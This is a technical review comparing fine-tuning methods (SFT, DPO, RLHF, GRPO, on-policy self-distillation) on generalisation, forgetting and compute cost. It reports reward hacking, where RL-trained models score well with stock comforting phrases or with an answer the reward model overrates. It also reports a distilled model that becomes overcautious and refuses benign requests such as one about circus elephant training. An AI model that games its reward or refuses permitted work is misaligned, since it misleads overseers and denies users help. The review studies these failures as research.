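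Reinforcement learning also selects its own training data. In *Why Does RL Generalize Better Than SFT?*, Lu, Feng and colleagues (2026) argue that, in models that handle images and text, reinforcement learning generalizes better because it implicitly favors problems of medium difficulty. GRPO, a relative of PPO that compares several answers to the same prompt, shows how this can happen. If all the answers pass or all fail, none is better than average, so the reward provides no training signal. With eight answers per problem, this happens about 92% of the time for problems the model solves at a rate of either 99% or 1%, but less than 1% of the time for problems it solves at a rate of 50%.

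The loss still has some effect of its own. Zhou and colleagues' variant of SFT reduces an example's weight to 37% if it fits the model one standard deviation worse than the batch average, and to 14% if it fits two standard deviations worse. It beat ordinary SFT on mathematics when both started from the same models and trained for the same number of steps. But giving an example very little weight is close to leaving it out, so this change to the loss works partly by changing which data the model effectively learns from.

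Generalisation seems to depend more on the data than on the loss. Anthropic kept the loss the same and obtained misalignment rates between 1% and 19% by changing the answers. Google DeepMind changed the loss while keeping the data similar, and saw little difference. The cheese experiment adds a third factor, earlier training, which differed between its two models while the loss and fine-tuning data were the same.

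This doesn't make reinforcement learning unnecessary, because in both studies where SFT beat it, the best answers came largely from a model that reinforcement learning had already improved. *Supervised Fine-Tuning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (2026) also reports mixed evidence on combining the two, with SFT helping later reinforcement learning mainly when the base model is weak. Revision can also supply better answers, even where no program can check the result. But the studies that matched SFT and reinforcement learning most carefully used puzzles and mathematics, where answers are easy to check, and none of them trained on revised answers.

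## Which methods are stable, and what does each do to abilities the model already had?

SFT is the easiest method to run, but in recent comparisons it has done the most damage to abilities the model already had. Reinforcement learning has preserved them best, at least on tasks whose answers a program can check, though its training can go wrong in more ways. DPO trains stably, but a falling loss doesn't reliably predict how the model will behave on unfamiliar prompts. Fine-tuning on revised answers should do less damage than most SFT because the answers are closer to the model's own writing. The most similar experiments suggest that this works well only if developers keep generating new answers as the model changes.

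Researchers call a method "stable" when training converges without breaking down, when results vary little with the settings and random seed, or when the model keeps its earlier abilities. A method may be stable in one sense but not the others. For example, SFT nearly always converges but can still erase skills.

### Reward hacking and the KL penalty

Reinforcement learning searches for answers that score well under a reward model, which only approximates people's judgement. Reward hacking occurs when the search finds answers that score well but lack the quality the reward was meant to measure. In Constitutional AI, overtrained RL-CAI models answered most red-team prompts with stock phrases of comfort such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for". Such phrases probably won comparisons where they suited the conversation, and the reward model then scored them highly regardless of context.

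The three-answer example shows how much depends on the KL weight $\beta$. Add a fourth answer, D, which the starting model gives once in 1,000 times. D is worthless, with a true reward of 0, but the reward model wrongly scores it 3. The RLHF optimum is then:

| KL weight $\beta$ | Probability of D | Average score from the reward model | Average true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 0.60 | 0.57 |
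| 0.5 | 11% | 0.95 | 0.61 |
| 0.2 | 99% | 2.98 | 0.01 |

Weakening the penalty from 1 to 0.5 improves the model slightly, but weakening it to 0.2 ruins it. The reward model's score rises throughout, so developers need fresh human judgements, or at least a different judge, to notice the problem. In practice, training stops before it reaches the optimum, so the result is also sensitive to the number of steps.

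PPO has many more settings, including the learning rates of the policy and the value function, the limit on each update and the number of updates per batch. Results also depend on the algorithm. In *Retaining by Doing*, Chen, Razin and colleagues (2025) trained Llama 3.1 8B on an arithmetic puzzle with two reinforcement-learning algorithms and the same pass/fail reward. GRPO raised accuracy by 60 percentage points, while REINFORCE, a simpler algorithm that doesn't compare answers to the same prompt, raised it by 8.

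The same method can also work on one model and fail on another. In *Constitutional On-Policy Safety Distillation*, Wen, Liu and colleagues (2026) used GRPO with a reward for both safety and helpfulness on three models that handle images and text. On one benchmark, the share of safe requests the models complied with fell from over 90% to just over half for two of them and hardly changed for the third.

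### How DPO can lower the preferred answer

DPO has no separate reward model to exploit and samples no text during training, so it avoids many of these problems. As noted earlier, though, it can make the preferred answer less probable, an effect also called likelihood displacement. A short calculation shows when this happens. Let $g_w$ and $g_l$ be the gradients of the log-probabilities of the preferred and rejected answers. A small DPO step moves the parameters in the direction $g_w - g_l$, which changes the two log-probabilities in proportion to

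$$\Delta\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x) \propto \|g_w\|^2 - g_w\cdot g_l, \qquad \Delta\log\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x) \propto g_w\cdot g_l - \|g_l\|^2$$

A small DPO gradient step widens the gap between the log-probabilities of the preferred and rejected answers in proportion to $\|g_w - g_l\|^2$, where $g_w$ and $g_l$ are the gradients of those log-probabilities. This quantity is never negative, so the loss falls. But the preferred answer becomes less likely whenever $g_w\cdot g_l$ exceeds $\|g_w\|^2$. If $\|g_w\|^2 = 1$, $\|g_l\|^2 = 4$ and $g_w\cdot g_l = 1.6$, the preferred answer's log-probability falls by 0.6 units and the rejected answer's by 2.4, so the loss falls even though both answers have become less likely.

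The product $g_w\cdot g_l$ tends to be large when the answers resemble each other. *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) calls the effect "semantic spillover", in which raising or lowering the probability of one answer also moves the probability of others with a similar meaning. *DPO-Shift* (2025) found that preferred answers lost probability on test prompts as well as training prompts, and also points to the similarity of the paired answers as an explanation. In earlier work cited by *Stable Preference Optimization* (2025), DPO moved the lost probability towards undesirable outputs when answers were a single token.

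This is a concern for DPO on drafts and revisions, since a lightly edited draft is nearly identical to its revision. Text before the first edit cancels out of the gradient (see the earlier section on DPO), but similar text after the edit does not.

*Differential Information Distribution* (2025) disputes that displacement is a fault. It argues that preferred answers are often already among the reference model's most probable answers. If people value many different qualities, a better model spreads its probability over a wider range of answers, so those preferred answers become less probable even as alignment improves.

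Both accounts can be right, because they describe the lost probability moving to different answers. If a good answer falls from 2% to 1% while a hundred equally good ones become more likely, users are no worse off. Developers can't distinguish this from a real failure by looking only at the preferred answer's probability, so they have to check what the model now writes.

### Longer answers, overfitting and unfamiliar prompts

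DPO can also make answers longer. Its implicit reward is a sum over tokens, so small per-token changes add up to more in longer answers. If training makes every token 1% more likely than under the reference model, a 100-token answer gains about $1\beta$ in implicit reward and a 400-token answer about $4\beta$. Where people or model judges already prefer longer answers, training can reduce the loss by increasing length instead of quality. SimPO, which averages over tokens, is partly an attempt to remove this bias. RLHF has a similar weakness when the reward model has learned to score longer answers higher.

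Developers usually monitor the gap in implicit reward, but a large gap doesn't guarantee good behaviour either. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Safety Alignment via Balanced Direct Preference Optimization*, measured how strongly each answer depends on its prompt by comparing the model's uncertainty with and without the prompt. They divided 20,000 safety pairs into those whose two answers scored similarly on this measure and those whose answers scored very differently. Training with standard DPO on the unequal pairs produced larger reward gaps, but training on the similar pairs produced safer models. For Mistral 7B the safety benefit was small, at 1.3% on one benchmark and 4% on another.

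Kumar, Smith and Yadav (2026), in *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment*, give stronger evidence of weak generalisation. They used pairs of safe and unsafe answers to run DPO on three models of 8 to 9 billion parameters whose safety training had been removed. On three benchmarks of unfamiliar harmful requests, the models still gave harmful answers 23.5% of the time on average. The rate ranged from about 10% for Yi-1.5-9B to 38% for Qwen3-8B, with the same data and nearly the same settings. On one benchmark, Qwen3-8B's results had a standard deviation of 10 percentage points across three random seeds.

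Kumar and colleagues then sorted the pairs by difficulty, based on whether the untrained model's own answer was closer to the safe or the unsafe one. They trained in three stages, from easy pairs to hard ones, using the latest model as the new reference at the start of each stage. The average rate of harmful answers fell to 9.9%. In categories that each made up less than 5% of the training prompts, it fell from 29.7% to 7.5%.

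On held-out pairs from the training distribution, the two versions performed almost equally. For Qwen3-8B, standard DPO ranked 86.1% of pairs correctly and the staged version 88.8%. Testing only on such pairs would have missed most of the difference in safety. The study shows that DPO's results depend heavily on the order of training and the reference model, but it has no SFT or PPO baseline, so it doesn't show whether another loss would have done better.

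Some of DPO's apparent failures come from labels that don't show whether an answer is safe. In PKU-SafeRLHF, a popular dataset of safety comparisons, "chosen" only means that an answer was the safer of two, and a GPT-4o-mini judge rated 82% of the chosen answers unsafe. In an older Anthropic dataset, the same judge rated 87% of the "rejected" answers safe. Kumar and colleagues removed pairs with an unsafe chosen answer or a safe rejected one before training.

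### Why a well-behaved loss can erase old skills

SFT's loss has a fixed target and a lower bound, and for a single token its gradient on any logit is never larger than one in magnitude. SFT also needs no reward model, so training can't exploit a reward model's mistakes. But unlike RLHF and DPO, SFT doesn't include the starting model in its objective. If the targets are far from what the model used to write, nothing in the loss penalizes the model for moving all the way to them.

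The targets are also stricter than they need to be. *Self-Distillation for Supervised Fine-Tuning* (Zhu, An and colleagues, 2026) points out that SFT treats every token other than the demonstrated one as equally wrong. If the target begins "Paris is the capital", the loss lowers the probability of "The capital is Paris" just as it does for nonsense. *MixSD* (2026) proposes that forgetting comes mainly from target tokens that the starting model considers unlikely. Learning these tokens changes the model's parameters more than learning likely ones does, and the larger changes disturb other behaviour.

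Developers can reduce the damage by lowering the learning rate, but the model can then learn the new task less well. When Chen and colleagues cut the rate to a tenth, the model forgot less during SFT but did not reach the same accuracy on the new task, even with ten passes through the data instead of two. Training a small set of added weights, called LoRA, can also help. *Learning without Overwriting* (2026) cites work on code in which LoRA caused less forgetting than training the whole model.

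### RL's Razor

A model can keep its old abilities simply by learning little, so a fair comparison has to hold performance on the new task constant. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) trained dozens of models with different settings for each method and compared the best trade-offs between learning the new task and keeping old abilities. They trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on mathematics, chemistry questions or tool use, and a robot-control model on picking up a can. For the language models, they measured old abilities on six unrelated benchmarks.

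When reinforcement learning and SFT reached equal performance on the new task, reinforcement learning had barely changed the model's scores on the old benchmarks, while SFT had lowered them substantially, especially in mathematics. Larger models, with 7 and 14 billion parameters, started at a higher level but showed the same trade-off when fine-tuned with SFT on the chemistry task.

The researchers then looked for a quantity that predicts forgetting whatever the method. The best was the KL divergence from the original model $\pi_0$, measured on prompts from the new task:

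$$\mathbb{E}_{x}\big[\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_0(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)\big)\big]$$

Conveniently, measuring this divergence requires no data from the old tasks. To study it with little compute, the experiments used a small network trained to recognise whether a handwritten digit was odd or even, counting any digit of the correct parity as a right answer. A curve based on the divergence explained 96% of the variation in forgetting, while measures of how far the weights had moved explained 34% to 58%. In the language models, the divergence explained 71%.

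The three-answer example shows why equally successful models can diverge from the starting model by different amounts. Suppose A and B pass a test and C fails, and two trained models each pass 99% of the time. The first keeps A and B in their original ratio, giving A, B and C probabilities of 28%, 71% and 1%. The second has learned from a writer who nearly always gives A, and its probabilities are 98%, 1% and 1%. The divergence from the starting model is 0.78 for the first and 2.66 for the second, so by this measure the second should forget more, even though both have the same pass rate.

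Reinforcement learning tends towards the first kind of solution because it strengthens answers the model already gives. Shenfeld and colleagues prove that, with a pass/fail reward, policy-gradient training converges to the successful policy closest to its starting point. Neural networks only roughly meet the proof's assumptions, and the proof uses the divergence in the opposite direction from the formula above. The direction seems to matter little, since the reversed divergence still explained 93% of the forgetting in the digit task.

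Two more tests suggest that the training targets matter more than the loss. For the digit task, the researchers calculated the correct labels closest to the original network's predictions. SFT on those labels caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning. In the other test, SFT on data from a model trained with reinforcement learning matched that model's trade-off.

The main comparison between SFT and reinforcement learning also varied whose text the model learned from. SFT used answers from DeepSeek R1 for mathematics and GPT-4o for chemistry, while reinforcement learning used the model's own. On the chemistry task, the researchers separated the effect of the text's source from that of the training method. SFT on the model's own correct answers, newly sampled throughout training, behaved like GRPO. SimPO on fixed pairs of other models' correct and incorrect answers behaved like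 ordinary SFT. This suggests that the model kept its old abilities because it trained on its own fresh text, rather than because it learned from rejected answers. DPO on a fixed dataset therefore probably harms old abilities as SFT does, although its reference model may limit the harm somewhat.

### Does text in the model's own words protect it?

Revised answers fall between the two kinds of data in that experiment. The model wrote them, but under extra instructions and usually all at once before training. Chen and colleagues tested something close to this. They compared GRPO with SFT on correct answers from a much larger model, Llama 3.3 70B, and with SFT on correct answers that the starting model had written itself. For Llama 3.1 8B, the gap between GRPO and SFT on the larger model's answers was very wide:

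| New task | SFT: gain | SFT: average loss elsewhere | GRPO: gain | GRPO: average loss elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Following instructions | 25.2 | 27.8 | 18.4 | 3.4 |
| General knowledge | 11.1 | 38.5 | 14.6 | −0.2 |
| Arithmetic puzzle | 25.5 | 36.4 | 60.4 | −0.5 |

The figures are in percentage points, and a negative loss means a slight improvement. The tests of other abilities included two safety benchmarks, so SFT also erased some of the model's earlier safety training.

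SFT on the starting model's own answers still caused much more forgetting than GRPO for a similar gain. When the model wrote new answers at the start of each epoch, SFT matched or exceeded the accuracy of training on the larger model's answers, with little or no forgetting. *TMS* (2026) suggests that fixed answers cause forgetting because the model changes during training, so text that was once on-policy becomes less so with every update.

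The KL penalty contributed little to GRPO's advantage, since removing it made almost no difference except when Llama models learned to follow instructions. The penalty remains useful against reward hacking, but these tasks left much less room for hacking because a program checked the answers.

Chen and colleagues also report that KL divergence did not always predict forgetting. This weakens the claim that the relationship is a general law, though in both studies training on the model's current outputs helped reduce forgetting.

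The results suggest possible problems with Constitutional AI's supervised stage without establishing them. Bai and colleagues generated the revisions in a single round but trained on them only once, which gives the data less time to become stale. They also started from a pretrained model that had little safety training to lose.

Other studies support having a model put training answers into its own words. In *RAFT* (2026), a model rewrites reference answers in its usual style to reduce forgetting, and a filter removes rewrites that change the meaning. When Wen and colleagues left self-generated answers out of one stage of their training, the final model scored 64.6 instead of 72.7 on a visual mathematics test, while its safety hardly changed.

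Zhu and colleagues kept the reference text but trained the model to match, at every token, the probabilities of a copy of itself that had been given the correct answer, instead of the single demonstrated token. Across four models, this raised average accuracy on new tasks by 0.6 to 1.8 percentage points compared with SFT. After training on tool use, scores on general benchmarks were up to 0.8 points higher. Training on single-token targets therefore seems to account for some of the damage, but not most of it.

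### On-policy self-distillation

If fresh answers help at every epoch, the natural extreme is to generate them at every step. On-policy self-distillation combines this with context distillation. Two copies of the model take part. The student sees only the user's prompt $x$ and writes an answer $\hat y$. The teacher also sees extra text $C$, such as a set of principles. At each point in the student's answer, the teacher supplies the probabilities it would have given to every possible next token, and the student moves towards them. The loss is

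$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{x,\;\hat y\sim\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)} \sum_t \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x,\hat y_{<t})\,\|\,\pi_T(\cdot\mid x,C,\hat y_{<t})\big)$$

The method needs no reward model or labelled answers, and it never produces revised text. If the student gives "Sure" a 90% probability as the first word of its answer to a harmful request and the teacher gives it 5%, the loss immediately pushes the student's probability for that word down. A reward model would instead give one score to the entire answer.

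Training a student on its own text also prepares it for its own mistakes. *A Survey of On-Policy Distillation for Large Language Models* (Song and Zheng, 2026) traces this argument to earlier work on imitation. A learner trained only on an expert's good decisions may not learn how to continue after a bad one, so its total error can grow with the square of the task's length. Supervising the learner after its own mistakes reduces this growth if the teacher can recover from them, but even a good teacher may give misleading guidance after a badly flawed beginning.

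The order of the two distributions in the KL divergence also matters. SFT trains the student to cover all the target's answers, whereas this loss averages over the student's own answers and penalises those that have low probability under the teacher. Both would give the same result if the student could copy its teacher perfectly. Otherwise, this loss may make the student drop some of the teacher's less common answers.

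An earlier version of the method, SDFT, shows the teacher a correct answer instead of principles. In experiments by Zhu and colleagues, SDFT usually preserved old abilities better than SFT, sometimes because the model had learned so little. When they used SDFT to train Llama 3.1 8B on tool use, its average score on general benchmarks stayed at 66.0%, but its tool-use accuracy fell from 53% to 35%, while SFT raised that accuracy to 66%. SDFT didn't always preserve old abilities, since it lowered Qwen3-8B-Base's score on a test of following instructions from 41% to 17%.

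### PolicyAlign

Wu, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *PolicyAlign*, applied on-policy self-distillation to written safety policies. They first had GPT-5.4 invent requests that would violate a policy. They then chose the requests for which the policy made the most difference to the model's behaviour. For each request, the model wrote one answer $y_S$ without the policy and another $y_T$ with it. The selection score was

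$$s(x) = \bar\ell_\theta(y_S\mid x) - \bar\ell_\theta(y_T\mid x)$$

where $\bar\ell_\theta$ is the average log-probability per token under the model without the policy. A high score means that the model considers its usual answer natural and the policy-guided one surprising. Random selection gave much worse results: models resisted 74% of attacks on one jailbreak benchmark, compared with 88% after selection.

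The teacher was a slowly moving average of the student, so it changed along with the student but more gradually. Training took only 50 steps. For Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the results were:

| Method | Successful attacks, average of four tests | Harmless requests answered | General abilities, average of three tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 31.5% | 94.4% | 43.8% |
| Policy in the prompt | 19.3% | 85.2% | 44.9% |
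| SFT on the data generator's safe answers | 8.0% | 81.6% | 38.0% |
| GRPO with a judge that reads the policy | 7.5% | 82.0% | 43.6% |
| PolicyAlign | 7.0% | 88.8% | 44.6% |

SFT did nearly as well as PolicyAlign on safety but lost almost six points of general ability, while PolicyAlign lost none. SFT's score on a mathematics test fell by 13 points. The pattern was the same in finance, where SFT reduced accuracy on questions about company accounts from 42% to 35% and PolicyAlign left it unchanged.

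The SFT baseline used answers from another model, so it doesn't show how SFT on revised answers would compare. GRPO is the more informative baseline because, like PolicyAlign, it trained on the model's own text. It preserved general abilities about equally well, which suggests that PolicyAlign's retention comes from on-policy data rather than from distillation itself. PolicyAlign's clearest advantage over GRPO was in answering harmless requests that sound dangerous, though it still did worse on these than the original model.

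### The collapse into short, cautious answers

Wen and colleagues tried the same basic method on Qwen3-VL-4B, with a safety constitution as the teacher's extra text. The model became much safer, with its score on one benchmark rising from 69% to 99%, but its answers became short and repetitive. When judges compared its helpfulness with the original model's, its win rate was 25%, where 50% would mean the two were equally helpful.

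One example concerns how circuses train elephants. The original model described the techniques and condemned them as abusive. The fine-tuned model opened by refusing, called such training cruel, and offered to suggest sanctuaries.

Self-distillation made the model less helpful because the teacher, with the constitution in its prompt, wrote shorter, less varied and more cautious answers, and the KL divergence penalised the student for anything longer or more explanatory. Adding some KL divergence in the opposite direction restored most of the helpfulness but lost most of the safety gain. In mathematics, self-distillation can also fail because the student learns shortcuts from a teacher that has seen the solution. Wen and colleagues found little overlap between the constitution's wording and the model's answers, so copying did not cause the loss of helpfulness.

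They explain this with a geometric model in which safety and expressiveness are directions with a negative correlation $\rho$. Pushing a language model towards safety therefore pushes it away from expressive answers, in proportion to $|\rho|/(1-\rho^2)$. This factor is 0.67 when $\rho$ is −0.5 and 2.2 when $\rho$ is −0.8. The geometric explanation is plausible, but the measurements of the teacher's own answers are better evidence.

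COPSD corrects the teacher before distillation, using SFT on two kinds of example. Some pair the constitution with the model's original answers to ordinary requests, which trains the teacher to keep its writing style when given the constitution. The others use safe answers from stronger models. The original model rewrites these in its own words, and the researchers select rewrites to match its usual answer lengths.

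| Training of Qwen3-VL-4B | Safety win rate | Helpfulness win rate | Safe requests answered | Visual mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 50% | 95% | 74.8 |
| Self-distillation alone | 65% | 25% | 97% | – |
| SFT | 60% | 56% | 96% | 69.4 |
| GRPO | 64% | 51% | 52% | 57.3 |
| COPSD | 78% | 81% | 95% | 72.7 |

GRPO remained safer on some other benchmarks, but no other method in the table combined such large gains with so little loss of ability. The result depended on preparing the teacher carefully. With five epochs of SFT instead of two, the final model's safety win rate fell from 78% to 56%. COPSD also relies on stronger models, so its results don't show that a model can fix the problem using only its own text.

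The collapsed model still answered 97% of safe requests, so counting refusals would not have revealed the collapse. PolicyAlign relied mainly on such a count to check for excessive caution. Its short training and slowly changing teacher may have prevented a similar collapse, but confirming that would require measuring answer length and helpfulness.

### Learning from users' follow-up messages

The teacher's extra text can also come from the user. Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, gave the teacher the message a user sent after reading an answer. In their example, a user asks whether water is wet and requests a yes or no. The model replies that yes, water is wet, and the user complains about getting more than one word. The teacher, a copy of the model with the complaint in its context, gives the extra words a much lower probability,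 so training lowers their probability in the original answer.

Let $p_i$ be the probability that the model gives to token $i$ of the answer without the follow-up, and $p_i'$ the probability that it gives to the same token after reading the follow-up. The size and direction of the push are

$$A_i = \log\frac{p_i'}{p_i}$$

The user's follow-up works like the critique in Constitutional AI, but no revision is needed. If the user changes the subject instead, the two probabilities are nearly equal and the model hardly changes.

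The researchers trained on about 14,000 real conversations, mostly chosen because users had given feedback. Qwen3-8B improved on every main benchmark. For example, it rose from 49.3% to 51.9% on AlpacaEval 2.0 and from 62.5% to 63.3% on a knowledge test. The smaller Qwen3-4B gained 8.2 points on AlpacaEval 2.0 but lost 1.2 points on hard mathematics and coding prompts. The training was off-policy because GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had written the answers in these conversations, so it only approximated the intended method.

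Ordinary SFT on the same answers cut Qwen3-4B's AlpacaEval score from 37.9% to 18.9% and its knowledge score from 58.1% to 51.2%. Users had expressed some dissatisfaction in more than half of the conversations, and SFT made the disappointing answers more likely along with the good ones. SFT on answers revised to address the complaints would have been a fairer test of the SFT loss.

In simulations, the method also adapted quickly to individual users. After 50 interactions with a user who liked short, casual answers, the trained model's summaries beat the original's more than 85% of the time. When the simulated user's preferences reversed, the model adapted to the new ones. This flexibility is also a risk, because the method cannot distinguish a reasonable complaint from a persistent attempt to weaken a safety rule. Kleine Buening and colleagues suggest giving the teacher written principles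 along with the user's message. The model would then have to resolve any conflict between them.

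## How much computation and memory does each method need?

Fine-tuning on revised answers needs the least memory of the three methods, and with a single round of revision it also needs the least computation. Most of that computation goes into generating the data rather than training on it, so with a few more rounds or a larger reviser, the method can need more computation than DPO or even RLHF. In recent projects, reinforcement learning has usually taken many times as long as SFT or DPO, a wider gap than you would expect from the number of arithmetic operations alone.

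### The usual estimates

Most of a language model's arithmetic is multiplying numbers by its parameters and adding up the results. Processing one token takes about one multiplication and one addition per parameter, or $2N$ operations for a model with $N$ parameters. Training takes about $6N$ per token, because computing the gradients backwards through the network takes another $4N$. These estimates come from *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020).

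The rule leaves out some of the computation for attention, the step that relates each token to earlier ones. *CWM* (2025) gives this part as $6SdL$ operations per training token, for a text of $S$ tokens and a model with $L$ layers of width $d$. With 32 layers of width 4,096, a common shape for a model of 8 billion parameters, it adds about 2% to the rule's estimate for a text of 1,400 tokens and 54% for one of 32,768. The rule therefore works well for ordinary answers but badly underestimates the computation for very long chains of thought.

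Memory depends mainly on whether training changes a model or leaves it frozen. A frozen parameter takes 2 bytes. A trained one takes about 16, which *ZeRO* (2019) counted as follows:

- 2 bytes for the parameter
- 2 bytes for its gradient
- 4 bytes for a more precise copy of the parameter
- 8 bytes for two running averages kept by Adam, the usual optimiser

*Placement Semantics for Distributed Deep Learning* (2026) still uses this count, but *M+Adam* (2026) lists setups with lower-precision numbers that need only 8 to 10 bytes. Training also needs memory for the network's intermediate results. Software can save some of this memory by discarding the results and recomputing them later, which increases training computation from about $6N$ to $8N$ operations per token, as *Efficient Large-Scale Language Model Training on GPU Clusters Using Megatron-LM* (2021) explains.

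### One example for all three methods

Suppose developers train an 8-billion-parameter model on 50,000 prompts, using each prompt once. Each prompt has 200 tokens, each answer 400, each critique 200, and each instruction to a reviser or judge 100. All the models are the same size, and each pass processes its whole input without reusing earlier computation.

| Method and step | Tokens per prompt | Operations per token | Operations per prompt |
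|---|---|---|---|
| **Revision and SFT** | | | |
| Write the draft | 600 | $2N$ | $1{,}200N$ |
| Read the draft and write a critique | 900 | $2N$ | $1{,}800N$ |
| Read everything so far and write the revision | 1,400 | $2N$ | $2{,}800N$ |
| Train on the prompt and revision | 600 | $6N$ | $3{,}600N$ |
| **DPO with AI-labelled pairs** | | | |
| Write two answers | 1,200 | $2N$ | $2{,}400N$ |
| Judge the pair | 1,100 | $2N$ | $2{,}200N$ |
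| Run the reference model on both answers | 1,200 | $2N$ | $2{,}400N$ |
| Train on both answers | 1,200 | $6N$ | $7{,}200N$ |
| **RLHF with PPO** | | | |
| Write two answers for people to compare | 1,200 | $2N$ | $2{,}400N$ |
| Train the reward model on the pair | 1,200 | $6N$ | $7{,}200N$ |
| Write a new answer | 600 | $2N$ | $1{,}200N$ |
| Run the reward model, reference model and value function on it | 1,800 | $2N$ | $3{,}600N$ |
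| Train the policy and value function | 1,200 | $6N$ | $7{,}200N$ |

The totals per prompt are $9{,}400N$, $14{,}200N$ and $21{,}600N$. Multiplying by 8 billion parameters and 50,000 prompts gives:

- **Revision and SFT:** $3.8 \times 10^{18}$ operations
- **DPO:** $5.7 \times 10^{18}$ operations
- **RLHF:** $8.6 \times 10^{18}$ operations

Revision uses about 62% of its operations to generate the draft, critique and revised answer, while DPO uses only 32% of its operations to write and judge the pairs. SFT takes $1.4 \times 10^{18}$ operations, compared with $3.8 \times 10^{18}$ for DPO's training and reference passes.

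The memory for weights and optimiser follows from the number of models:

| Method | Trained, at 16 bytes | Frozen, at 2 bytes | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | Model | None | 128 GB |
| DPO | Model | Reference model | 144 GB |
| PPO | Policy and value function | Reward model and reference model | 288 GB |

The H100, a GPU that many of the projects below used, has 80 GB of memory, so SFT and DPO would each need at least two H100s and PPO at least four. GRPO would need less memory than PPO, 160 GB in total, because it has no value function.

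Developers can reduce these figures by training only a small adapter on top of a frozen model. Paramkusham (2026), in *Trustworthiness Costs of Domain Adaptation in Small Language Models*, compressed the frozen weights to 4 bits and fine-tuned models of 1.1 to 2.6 billion parameters this way in about 6 to 10 GB of memory. Switching the adapter off restored the reference model, so DPO didn't need a second copy. Even without an adapter, developers can run the reference model once on a fixed set of pairs, store the results and remove the model from memory before training.

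### What changes the order

The ranking depends on choices that developers often make differently. These variations keep the other assumptions the same:

| Variation | Operations |
|---|---|
| Critique and revision written in one pass, then SFT | $3.0 \times 10^{18}$ |
| Two rounds of revision, then SFT on the last | $5.6 \times 10^{18}$ |
| Four rounds, then SFT on the last | $9.3 \times 10^{18}$ |
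| Four rounds, then SFT on all four revisions | $13.6 \times 10^{18}$ |
| One round, with a judge that discards half the revisions | $7.2 \times 10^{18}$ |
| One round, with a reviser of 32 billion parameters | $9.3 \times 10^{18}$ |
| DPO on drafts and their revisions | $6.2 \times 10^{18}$ |
| DPO on an existing set of labelled pairs | $3.8 \times 10^{18}$ |
| RLHF with a second PPO pass on new answers | $13.4 \times 10^{18}$ |
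| GRPO with eight answers per prompt, scored by a program | $19.2 \times 10^{18}$ |

Each further round of critique and revision adds $4{,}600N$ to the computation per prompt, which is more than the SFT that follows requires. Two rounds bring the total to about that of DPO, and four bring it above that of RLHF with one PPO pass. Constitutional AI trained on all four revisions, which takes more computation than training on fewer.

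For the filtering row, we assume that developers generate 100,000 revisions and the judge keeps 50,000. A stricter filter requires more revisions to keep the same number, and generating and judging them soon takes more computation than any other step.

A reviser four times the size of the model uses as much computation in one round as a reviser of the model's own size uses in four. The larger reviser may still be the better choice if its first revision is good, as SEFT's results suggest. Song and Zheng point out that working with a larger teacher leaves less computation for training the student, but that developers can spread the computation needed to prepare the teacher over several uses.

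DPO on existing pairs takes almost exactly as much computation as creating new revisions and training on them. Comparisons of the two methods therefore need to include the computation used to produce the data. Developers who already have a set of revised answers would need only the $1.4 \times 10^{18}$ operations for SFT.

Reuse also saves computation when developers try several settings. If they test four learning rates, they can use the same revisions for all four SFT runs, for a total of $8.1 \times 10^{18}$ operations. They can also use the same pairs and reference results for all four DPO runs, for a total of $14.3 \times 10^{18}$. PPO runs can share a reward model, but each run has to generate new answers, so the total is $23.0 \times 10^{18}$.

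### Tokens used by revision

In the example, one round of revision processes 2,900 tokens per prompt, 4.8 times as many as a draft alone. *Reflect*, which revises only when a draft scores poorly, used between 3.7 and 5.0 times as many tokens as a single answer written with the principles in the prompt. An adapted version of Self-Refine, an earlier method that repeats critique and revision, used far more:

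| Principles | Method | Tokens per answer | Relative to a single answer | Violations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Twelve unusual principles | Single answer | 742 | 1.0 | 7.7% |
| | Reflect | 3,717 | 5.0 | 3.5% |
| | Self-Refine, one cycle | 7,277 | 9.8 | 1.8% |
| | Self-Refine, full | 20,744 | 28.0 | 1.4% |
| Familiar principles | Single answer | 159 | 1.0 | 0.3% |
| | Reflect | 591 | 3.7 | 0.2% |
| | Self-Refine, one cycle | 4,502 | 28.2 | 0.6% |
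| | Self-Refine, full | 9,267 | 58.2 | 0.5% |

With the unusual principles, full Self-Refine cut violations to less than half of Reflect's rate, so the extra tokens helped. *Reflect* overstates its own method's performance on these principles when it describes the violation rates as comparable. The extra tokens were wasted on the familiar principles, which the model already followed. This suggests that revising selectively saves most when the drafts are already good.

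Training on revisions avoids this overhead when the model answers users. In the worked example, revising one answer takes an extra $4{,}600N$ operations. Creating the data and running SFT takes as many operations as revising about 102,000 answers, a number a popular assistant could pass within hours. Beyond that point, training uses less total computation than revising every answer, if the trained model answers as well as the reviser.

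### Measured training time

In an early measurement from InstructGPT, Türkoğlu cites 4.9 petaflop/s-days for SFT of the largest model and 60 for PPO, where one petaflop/s-day is $8.64 \times 10^{19}$ operations. PPO therefore took about 12 times as much computation as SFT, although the PPO figure includes extra pretraining steps mixed in to preserve other abilities. SFT and PPO together took less than 2% as much computation as pretraining GPT-3, which took 3,640 petaflop/s-days.

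*The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (Morrison, Smith and Strubell, 2026) gives the most detailed account for recent models. It reports the GPU-hours for every stage of Olmo 3, a family of open models from the Allen Institute for AI. Several smaller projects also published their training times. *Overlap, Unique and Conflict* (2026) trained models to find matching and contradictory statements in two texts. *Safety Mid-Training* (2026) compared SFT and GRPO on a model of 4 billion parameters, and *Glasseek* (2026) trained an agent for web research. *AnesTRACE* (2026) used SFT and DPO for decisions about anaesthesia, and *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* (2026) describes a reasoning model for Indian languages.

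| Project | SFT | DPO | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 Instruct, 7B | 167 | 225 | 3,777 |
| Olmo 3 Instruct, 32B | 647 | 775 | 5,706 |
| *Overlap, Unique and Conflict* | 11 | 33 | 160–320 |
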